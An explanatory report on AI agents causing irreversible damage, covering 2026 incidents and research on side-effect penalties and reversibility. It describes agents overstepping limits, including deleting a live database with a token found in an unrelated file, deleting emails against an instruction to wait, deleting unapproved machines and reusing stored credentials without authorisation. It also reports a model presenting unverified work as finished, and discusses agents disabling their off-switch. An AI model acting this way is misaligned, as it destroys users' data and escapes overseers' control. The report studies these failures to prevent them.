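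Some people respond by turning off approval requests. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users had let the agent act without approval. Users who do this may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when a long task is going wrong, but it doesn't help with a single command that deletes a disk in less than a second.

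An agent deciding whether to ask should consider more than the minute it takes someone to answer. Asking someone a needless question about a scratch file makes them less likely to read a later question about the only copy of the accounts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether people could recover from the action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

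The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. YoloFS denies access after a time limit, which is sensible when a command tries to read a private key. The same default would be dangerous for the infected server, because denying a request to disconnect it at 1:00 would leave it connected when the backup starts at 2:00. The company could decide in advance that the agent may disconnect a server without approval but may never wipe one.

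## What have AI agents done when an action could not be undone?

Companies rarely publish a full log of an agent's mistakes, so most of what outsiders know comes from users who lost data and from the companies that sold them the tools. But a few cases from 2026 are detailed enough to compare the information the agent had with what it could have checked.

### PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

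1. The agent found that some login details did not match.
2. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, a digital key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent a single delete command, and Railway's system carried it out at once.

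The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could have first looked up which service was using the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked Crane about the login details.

Waiting would have done little harm, because the problem was in a system that no customer used. Losing the live database would be far worse than a delay, so the agent should have asked first unless it was almost certain that the deletion was safe, and it was only guessing.

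The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

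Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of fires and hardware failures, even for customers who set up no backups. The deletion was therefore recoverable, but Crane didn't know that. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, so the agent had no good reason to count on recovery.

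The rescue also depended on which command the agent happened to use. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost the contents of a database asked for the same help and was told that the two cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of event. The other customer's command had erased data inside a volume that still existed.

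### A Meta researcher's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

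The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's main inbox was much larger, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this set off "context compaction". A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. If that version left out the instruction to wait, the agent would have kept sorting the inbox without waiting. But Yue has not fully established the cause. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

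The weeks of good behaviour were weak evidence about this risk. A small inbox might never trigger compaction, so the agent could have behaved well there even if compaction could remove the instruction. A trial on a full-sized copy of the main inbox would have been a better test. Yue could also have given the agent permission to read emails but not delete them, which would have prevented deletions even if the agent lost the instruction.

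It is unclear how many emails Yue lost for good. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page uses more cautious wording than the news reports, saying that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete them. Many email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for several weeks. The agent was working through a long list, so stopping it could at least save the emails it had not reached, whereas at PocketOS one command did all the damage.

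### The wrong virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its GPT-5.6 models, describes a case from OpenAI's internal use. A user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server), which the report calls 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, could not find those names in one namespace, a part of the system with its own list of names.

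GPT-5.6 Sol then chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are folders that hold a programmer's working copy of a project and can contain edits that exist nowhere else. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6, and it stopped when the user objected. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) describes this as the deletion of three machines, but OpenAI's summary mentions only the stopped programs and the removed worktrees.

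The failed search was a sign that the agent was looking in the wrong place, or that someone had already deleted the machines. Neither explanation meant that machines 5, 6 and 7 were the right ones to delete. The agent could have searched the other namespaces or asked the user. The running programs were another warning, since people don't usually leave work running on a machine they want to delete.

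OpenAI attributes misbehaviour of this kind mainly to the model being overeager to finish the task and interpreting instructions too permissively, so that it treats anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. The user had given the agent permission to delete three named machines and had not forbidden it to touch others, but most people would take that permission to exclude all other machines.

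OpenAI also suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause, especially at the highest reasoning settings. Instructions that stress persistence can make the problem worse. An agent that gave up more easily would have reported that it couldn't find machine 1, and the user could have corrected the name.

Another of OpenAI's examples resembles the PocketOS case. A job could not read its cloud files, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to use those credentials. The PocketOS agent ran on a different company's model, so the tendency to use any credentials an agent can find isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

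### Losses reported with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 developers began to report that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, collects three of these accounts, which rest on what the users posted:

- Joey Kudish said that the model finished the task correctly and then began a cleanup nobody had requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete folder path to a second agent, which started deleting files from Kudish's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. Kudish recovered them from backups.
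- Bruno Lemos said that the model damaged a live database. In a screenshot, the model says it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Tests like these often empty a database so that each run starts from the same point, which is harmless only if the database is a test copy.
- Matt Shumer said that the model removed almost all the files on a Mac. It used a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the trash. Shumer had given it full access to the computer.

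Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, investigated "a handful" of reports of deletions. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, he says the deletions most commonly happened when the agent had full access and ran with neither the sandbox, which confines it to a restricted area, nor auto review, which checks for high-risk actions and rejects them.

Sottiaux also describes the mistake itself. Mac and Linux computers store the location of the user's home directory in a variable, a named setting, called HOME. The model tried to change HOME so that it would point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. An error of this kind can happen as follows:

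1. The agent wants to run a program without touching the user's own files, so it sets HOME to a new temporary folder.
2. When the program has finished, the agent decides to remove the temporary folder.
3. It tells the computer to delete whatever folder HOME names.
4. If it gives that command in a new session, where the change from step 1 no longer applies, HOME names the user's real home directory, and the computer deletes that instead.

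The agent could have avoided this by running one harmless command to display the value of HOME before deleting anything. Anthropic's models may be prone to similar errors. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", in which two uses of one name get mixed up.

Sottiaux's explanation might fit Shumer's loss, but it can't explain all three reports. Emptying database tables has nothing to do with HOME, and Kudish described a bad path that one agent passed to another.

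According to Slashdot, OpenAI said that the agent should not behave this way even with full access, and it promised further safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by August, Codex was verifying the target of every deletion command before running it. OpenAI had also fixed one way that full access could be turned on by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that the company told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME and changed the model's training.

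### Failures of evidence, authority and design

An agent can delete the wrong thing because it treats a guess as a fact, or because it does something nobody has allowed. We can tell these failures apart by asking whether the deletion would have been acceptable if the agent's belief had been true. If HOME had pointed to the temporary folder, deleting that folder would have been fine, so that agent's only mistake was treating a guess as a fact. If the PocketOS volume had served only the staging environment, deleting it would have done less harm, but the agent would still have exceeded its authority, because nobody had asked for the deletion and the token was for something else.

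A design failure is a flaw in the system around the agent, such as an access key that grants too many permissions or an only backup stored with the original. It allows a mistake of either kind to do lasting damage.

| Case | Evidence: what the agent got wrong | Authority: which limit it crossed | Design: what made the harm possible or worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | It guessed that the volume served only staging | Nobody had asked for a deletion or given it the token for this job | The token opened the whole account, and deletion was immediate |
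| Yue's inbox | No specific error known | It had to wait for approval | The agent could delete emails without approval, and Yue could not stop it remotely |
| Virtual machines | It treated 5, 6 and 7 as substitutes for 1, 2 and 3 | The approval covered only the three named machines | Unclear |
| Home directories, in OpenAI's account | It mistook the real home directory for a temporary folder | None, if it meant to remove only its own temporary folder | It had full access and no sandbox |

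Yue's case is the hardest to classify. If the agent still had the instruction to wait when it acted, it disregarded that instruction. If compaction had already removed the instruction, the main fault was in software that let a safety rule disappear partway through a task.

The distinction matters because some remedies address only some of the causes. Codex's new check on deletion targets should catch a mistaken home directory. It might not have helped with the virtual machines, because the agent there acted on the machines it had chosen but lacked permission to touch them. A delay before permanent deletion helps whether the agent guessed wrongly or broke a rule, because a customer who notices in time can undo the deletion. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added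 the same delay there.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and a token restricted to staging should not have been able to reach the live database. But Crane wanted to limit which operations a token allowed, not just where it worked. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete that site's data.

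Crane says the agent also had written rules meant to prevent destructive commands, both in Cursor's standard instructions and in PocketOS's own project rules. Crane concludes that such instructions only advise a model, so a service such as Railway has to enforce the limit itself. The case supports that conclusion, because a token without permission to delete would have blocked the command however the agent interpreted its rules.

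### What an agent's explanation is worth

The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this reply a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the agent's own report.

An agent that has just destroyed someone's data will probably apologise and admit to breaking the rules whatever the cause, so its apology is weak evidence of what the cause was. The agent also wrote its explanation after learning what had happened, in reply to a question that invited it to criticise itself.

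The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, the software programmers use to track changes to code, unless the user asks for them. It does not mention storage volumes. The deletion clearly went against the rule's purpose, but it's less clear that the agent recognised the rule as relevant and broke it anyway.

Other parts of the reply are more useful because someone can check them against the log, which should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. The log can't confirm what the agent "decided" or "guessed" unless the agent wrote down its reasoning at the time.

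Reasoning written before the action is better evidence, and OpenAI's monitors rely on it, but it can be incomplete too. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose a tool failure, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished.

The same caution applies to OpenClaw's agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised to Yue and promised that "It won't happen again". The promise can't prevent a repeat unless it leads to a change in the agent's instructions or permissions. In Lemos's case, the explanation in the screenshot, that the integration tests were to blame, is also the model's own account.

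A Windows user lost files across an entire drive while using Codex. The user's post on OpenAI's forum, *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion*, includes only details that the available records confirm. It gives the time of the deletion, the folders affected and details of the drive.

### Why the incidents give no rate

Published incidents can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has counted the sessions in which they did not. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI told users the deletions happened "extremely rarely". Even a rare failure can harm many people if enough of them use the product.

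Press coverage can make a few cases look like many. The accounts by Ticong and 李 describe the same three developers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* is an AI-generated summary of press articles, so it adds no new evidence.

The reports are also weak evidence about which model is most dangerous. Lemos wrote that no other model had done this, but if such losses are rare with every model, most people who suffer one could say the same. OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work are better evidence. In them, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

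Complaints have continued since the August changes. A user called lasertiger reports in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that the newer GPT-6 Sol caused more than $10,000 in losses after being told to restart a server. One report is not enough to establish whether such losses have become more or less common.

Published cases probably overrepresent sudden, dramatic losses, because people notice them at once and share posts about them, and underrepresent quiet ones, such as the deletion of a file that someone needs only once a year.

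## How can an agent's objective penalise irreversible effects?

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat anything the user had not prohibited as allowed. Researchers had studied a version of this problem years earlier in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's designers write the reward function, a formula that sets the numerical reward for each situation or action.

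If the formula rewards an agent only for carrying a box across a room, the agent loses nothing by breaking a vase on the way. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would then have to think of everything else in the room as well. A side-effect penalty is meant to avoid this by lowering the reward for any change the task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

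total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. The baseline is the state the agent compares it with, *d* measures how far apart the two are, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Early methods penalised an agent if it could no longer return to its starting state. These methods fail when the task requires an irreversible step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of making an omelette. Breaking one egg already incurs the full penalty, so the agent has no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

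### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has cut off. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

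Suppose a box blocks the short route to a goal in a small grid. At first, the agent can reach all 20 possible states, each a combination of positions for the agent and the box. Pushing the box into a corner, where it will stay, makes 12 states unreachable, so the penalty is 12/20 = 0.6. Pushing it sideways makes only three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.15. The older method would give both pushes the maximum penalty of 1, because neither lets the agent return to the exact starting state.

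The weight β determines what the agent does. In the table, reaching the goal adds 50 to the agent's reward, each move subtracts 1, and the penalty applies once.

| Choice | Reward before the penalty | Total if β = 2 | Total if β = 10 | Total if β = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the box into the corner (5 moves) | 45 | 43.8 | 39 | −195 |
| Push it sideways (7 moves) | 43 | 42.7 | 41.5 | −17 |
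| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the safe route only if the penalty weight β is between about 4.4 and 287. It traps the box if β is lower and does nothing if β is higher.

In Krakovna and colleagues' version of this grid, agents with the older penalty pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability took the longer, safer route. But they tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. The experiment shows that a suitable weight exists, but it doesn't show that designers could find it without already knowing which side effects to look for.

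### What should the agent compare the world with?

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Using the starting state, an obvious choice, gives an agent a reason to stop other people from changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The agent couldn't restore the starting state once the sushi was eaten, so it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, which they call interference. An agent looking after a company's files might likewise stop a colleague from deleting their own drafts.

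The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It avoids this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can lead the agent to undo the result it was asked to achieve. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

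*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty counts each effect once, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. To detect delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after being dropped from a tall building, the agent also has to simulate what would happen after acting and after doing nothing.

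| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Possible failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world when the task began | It stops other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It undoes the good its task achieved |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | It leaves a delayed harm in place |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the last failure with an agent that has to open a door to go to the shops. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the stepwise penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. By the next step, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent would close the door.

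Krakovna and colleagues adopted Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline in a later version of their 2018 paper, but recommended the inaction baseline in their 2020 paper. Each baseline solves a real problem. An agent that closes the door and one that puts the vase back on the belt are both undoing something they caused, and the penalty does not distinguish the effect that was the purpose of the task from other effects.

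Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a stepwise penalty would not count spilled coffee against the agent, because the car would have crashed anyway. In the infected server example described earlier, the infection spreads if the agent does nothing. A penalty with an inaction baseline would therefore count wiping the server against the agent, but not letting the infection reach the backups.

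### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still expect to earn for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these amounts, compared with doing nothing:

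penalty = sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale.

The scale is usually the sum of the rewards the agent could earn on its auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Suppose three auxiliary goals would be worth 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 10, 2 and 3 after breaking a machine. The unscaled penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17.

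Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids, with 30 random auxiliary goals and a perfect model of each grid. "Yes" in the table means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Method | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch working | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
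| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The method's advantage over relative reachability seems to come mainly from the stepwise baseline and from penalising gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it were given those two changes.

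The auxiliary goals were unrelated to the side effects in the tests, yet in a simpler version of the method five random goals were enough to prevent them. Turner and colleagues explain that abilities are linked, so a trapped crate or a broken machine interferes with many different goals, and even an arbitrary sample is likely to include some of them.

### Rewarding what the agent could do next

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method gives the agent extra reward for being able to carry out whatever task might come next. In its basic form the reward is

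β × D × sum over possible tasks i of F(i) × V_i.

F(i) is the probability that task *i* comes next. V_i is γ^n, where *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task and γ is slightly below 1. Tasks that take longer therefore count for less, and impossible ones count for nothing. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If the only possible next task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes the older reversibility reward.

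The basic form creates a strong incentive to interfere. Suppose a person will eat some food unless the agent prevents it, and the next task might involve either the uneaten food or the empty plate. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by interfering whenever F(food) > (1 − γ) × F(plate), where F is the probability of each task and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent will take the food away unless the plate task is at least 100 times as likely as the food task.

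They therefore added an inaction baseline. If the agent would need *n* steps to complete a task and would have needed *n′* had it done nothing so far, it receives a reward of γ^max(n, n′). If the person would have eaten the food anyway, *n′* is infinite and saving the food earns nothing. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, whose penalty for each state is γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′). The agent can't change γ^n′, so it minimises the penalty by maximising γ^max(n, n′), which is also the reward under the first method.

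In four of the five test grids, the exact version of this method avoided every side effect and never interfered. On the fifth, a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but an approximate version reduced side effects from three per attempt to about one. A company's computer system has far more possible states than this puzzle, so the exact calculation would probably run out of memory there too.

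*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to robots that complete a series of tasks. In one example, a robot has to clear a block out of the way. A planner that planned only for the current task put the block where another one had to go next. The anticipatory planner used slightly more effort to put the block elsewhere and did not have to move it again.

### Learning to undo before going further

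An agent can also learn how to return and refuse to go where it can't. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One attempts the task and the other, the reset policy, puts everything back. They work together as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates Q_reset, its expected reward for getting back to the start if the agent takes that action. When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability of success.
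3. If Q_reset is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If several attempts to reset fail, a person has to put things back, which the researchers call a hard reset.

In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing the agent's learning. In a simulation where a robot arm pushed a puck, the method used half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward.

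Estimates of Q_reset may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of estimators. An optimistic agent stops only if all the estimates are below the threshold, while a pessimistic one stops if any of them is. In the grid, the pessimistic agent could not solve the task at higher thresholds because it would not explore, even though pessimism seems right when a mistake would be permanent. In the robot simulations, the choice between the two made little difference.

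The method treats every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a glass or pushed a block out of reach. The robot also has to experience a dangerous state, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when a single mistake does permanent damage, such as deleting a company's only copy of its accounts.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested Leave no Trace and similar methods in simulations where nobody rescues a trapped agent. A small risk at each step adds up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of becoming trapped at each step has about a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance after 5,000. In a navigation task with a large inescapable trap, agents using Leave no Trace ended up trapped in almost every run. When the same trap was weak enough to escape, they were never trapped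 at the end of a run.

They also built a "shield" that estimates the chance that the agent could recover from an action and overrides the action if that chance is too low. It reduced the share of runs in which the agent got trapped from 63% to zero with a small trap, but only from 93% to 91% with the largest. In another simulation, a robot arm had to deal with a cube already sliding towards the edge of a table. The software predicted falls very accurately (AUC 0.976 in the hardest setting), but the cube still fell in about 95% of runs because the arm couldn't reach around to stop it.

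### Learning from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility without learning how to reset. They trained a neural network on pairs of observations from an agent's experience to predict which came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably irreversible. For example, a vase is always intact before it is broken, whereas recordings of a door that people often open and close will show it open before it is closed about as often as the reverse.

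They define an action's degree of reversibility, φ, as the probability that an agent trying as well as possible gets back to the state it was in before the action. The action's "empirical reversibility" is how often that earlier state comes after the later one in experience that contains both. They prove that, for any fixed way of behaving, empirical reversibility is at least half the probability that the agent returns to the earlier state. An empirical reversibility near zero therefore shows that the agent rarely gets back when it behaves that way. If the agent tries every action often enough, a value near zero is also evidence that getting back is difficult in general.

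Designers can use the estimate to penalise actions or to reject any action that scores below a threshold. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the penalty on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes into place and can easily trap them. An agent with the penalty learned to solve all the levels and did better than one without it. In another test, where walking on grass spoiled it permanently, an agent with the rejection rule used estimates learned from earlier random behaviour. It learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, but it learned more slowly. A low threshold lets some irreversible actions through, while a high one can stop the agent from learning the task.

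The order of events can also reflect users' habits. If users never restore deleted files, deletion will look irreversible even when good backups exist. The opposite error, mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one, is more dangerous. If a program creates an empty file with the same name after each deletion, an agent that sees only file names could learn that deletion is reversible.

Shaik and Venkataraman also point out that the order of observations cannot show whether a robot could retrieve an object that is not moving. An object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next, as does one resting safely on a table. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only observations close together in time, which can hide long routes back, and for using one threshold everywhere. Its own method tracks how often the agent has actually returned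 to earlier states and adds a way to roll back mistakes. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent uses a reversibility classifier to detect when it may be stuck and should ask a person to intervene.

### Why uncertainty about people's wishes favours keeping options open

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct the function. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, correcting its reward function won't repair the equipment. An agent that may later receive a better objective therefore has a reason to remain able to pursue it.

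Suppose the robot would gain 0.1 on its current task by breaking a machine. There is a probability *q* that its objective is wrong. If it is wrong, there is a 50% chance that the correct objective requires the machine, and the robot would lose 1 by breaking it. Breaking the machine is worthwhile only if 0.1 > 0.5*q*, which means *q* must be below 20%. A robot that was certain its objective was correct would break the machine. Turner and colleagues suggest that the weight λ can loosely express how wrong the designers think the reward function might be.

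This is an option-value argument that assumes people will learn more about what they want, as well as about the world. It works only if someone can correct the agent later.

### A weight and a list of what matters

A general penalty is meant to spare designers from listing everything the agent should protect, but they still have to choose its weight. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task, and Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the weight until the agent becomes useful. Designers can use either method without knowing the possible side effects in advance. But if the task requires a large irreversible change, a weight low enough to allow it may also allow unnecessary damage.

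The designers also have to decide how much weight to give each state or goal. Suppose a company has *n* files, the agent can delete any of them but can't recreate them, and each state is a possible set of remaining files. Deleting one file makes half of all states unreachable, whether the file is a blank note or the company's accounts. Deleting *k* files makes 1 − 1/2^*k* of them unreachable. With equal weights, the first deletion adds 0.5 to the relative-reachability penalty, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. The penalty would give an agent that had already deleted nine scratch files almost no reason to spare the accounts.

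With attainable utility preservation, random goals worked in small grids where almost everything could matter, but on a real computer many would concern things that nobody cares about. Designers could instead make "open this file" a goal for each file and give the important ones more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for different states from human feedback. Both remedies bring back part of the list the penalty was meant to replace.

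### An agent that guards its own options

All of these penalties measure what the agent can do rather than what people can do. An agent can't pursue any goal after someone switches it off, so a penalty or reward based on its abilities could give it a reason to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues respond by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch would greatly increase what the agent could do later, so it would incur a large penalty.

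The reply works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose it can disable the switch now or at the next step. Doing nothing now barely reduces its abilities, because it could still disable the switch a step later. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250 at the discount rate from their experiments. Their simpler version, which compared one step at a time, disabled the switch at ordinary weights.

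Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with an inaction baseline, penalising gains as well as losses stopped the agent from disabling the switch. This result did not hold in another test, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the attempt. They add that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relates attainable utility preservation to the wider problem of AI systems that try to gain power.

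Penalising gains in power also gives an agent no reason to surrender power it already has. If an agent's administrator access lasts until someone removes it, giving up that access changes the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing, so the penalty discourages the agent from giving it up. If the access expires automatically, the same penalty discourages the agent from renewing it. Companies that use such a penalty should therefore make access expire automatically.

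### From grids to language-model agents

A language-model agent can't calculate its best possible reward for dozens of goals across every state of a company's network. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace those calculations with scores from smaller models, which they call overseers. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

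usefulness − λ × sum over overseers i of |score_i(action) − score_i(safe default)|.

They also adjust λ automatically after each step, by η × (loss − α), where the loss measures harm, α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The researchers prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed the target if the default is safe, the software observes the loss after every step, and the overseers score every other action differently from the default.

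Tests of the method used text adventure games where players can succeed by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table shows the results for one game.

| Target rate of avoidable violations | Actual rate | Average game reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose the safe default | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
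| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward, but the 5% target did reduce it. The rate in the first row is zero by definition, because the default was whichever action a model had judged to involve the fewest violations. The actual rates also stayed close to their targets in a separate test on software tasks.

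The games were used to measure ethical violations, not irreversible effects. The method is particularly weak at preventing irreversible effects because it becomes more cautious after a loss, when it is too late to recover a deleted file. A 10% target would also allow about 100 wrongful deletions in every 1,000 decisions. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

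Waghmare and Sufi assess reversibility outside the agent's objective. They cite relative reachability and Leave no Trace as precedents, but they label each tool in advance by how hard its effects are to undo. Their software asks for approval before any action whose effects can't be exactly reversed, and it treats unknown tools as irreversible by default. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. In the 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the software would have asked for approval every time. A simpler rule that asked before any action that changed something would have done so in 18 of them. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

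All 11 extra detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Nobody approved or refused anything in these replays, so they can't show how much harm the rule would prevent.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this line of work from side-effect penalties and learned reversibility to language models, and tries to train knowledge of a tool's effects into the model itself. None of the trained versions learned to ask the user which contact they meant when a new task left this unclear.

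## How are language-model agents trained to avoid irreversible mistakes?

A side-effect penalty assigns a number to every change an agent might make. OpenAI instead writes rules for how its models should behave, then uses reinforcement learning to reward examples of that behaviour.

### What the written rules ask for

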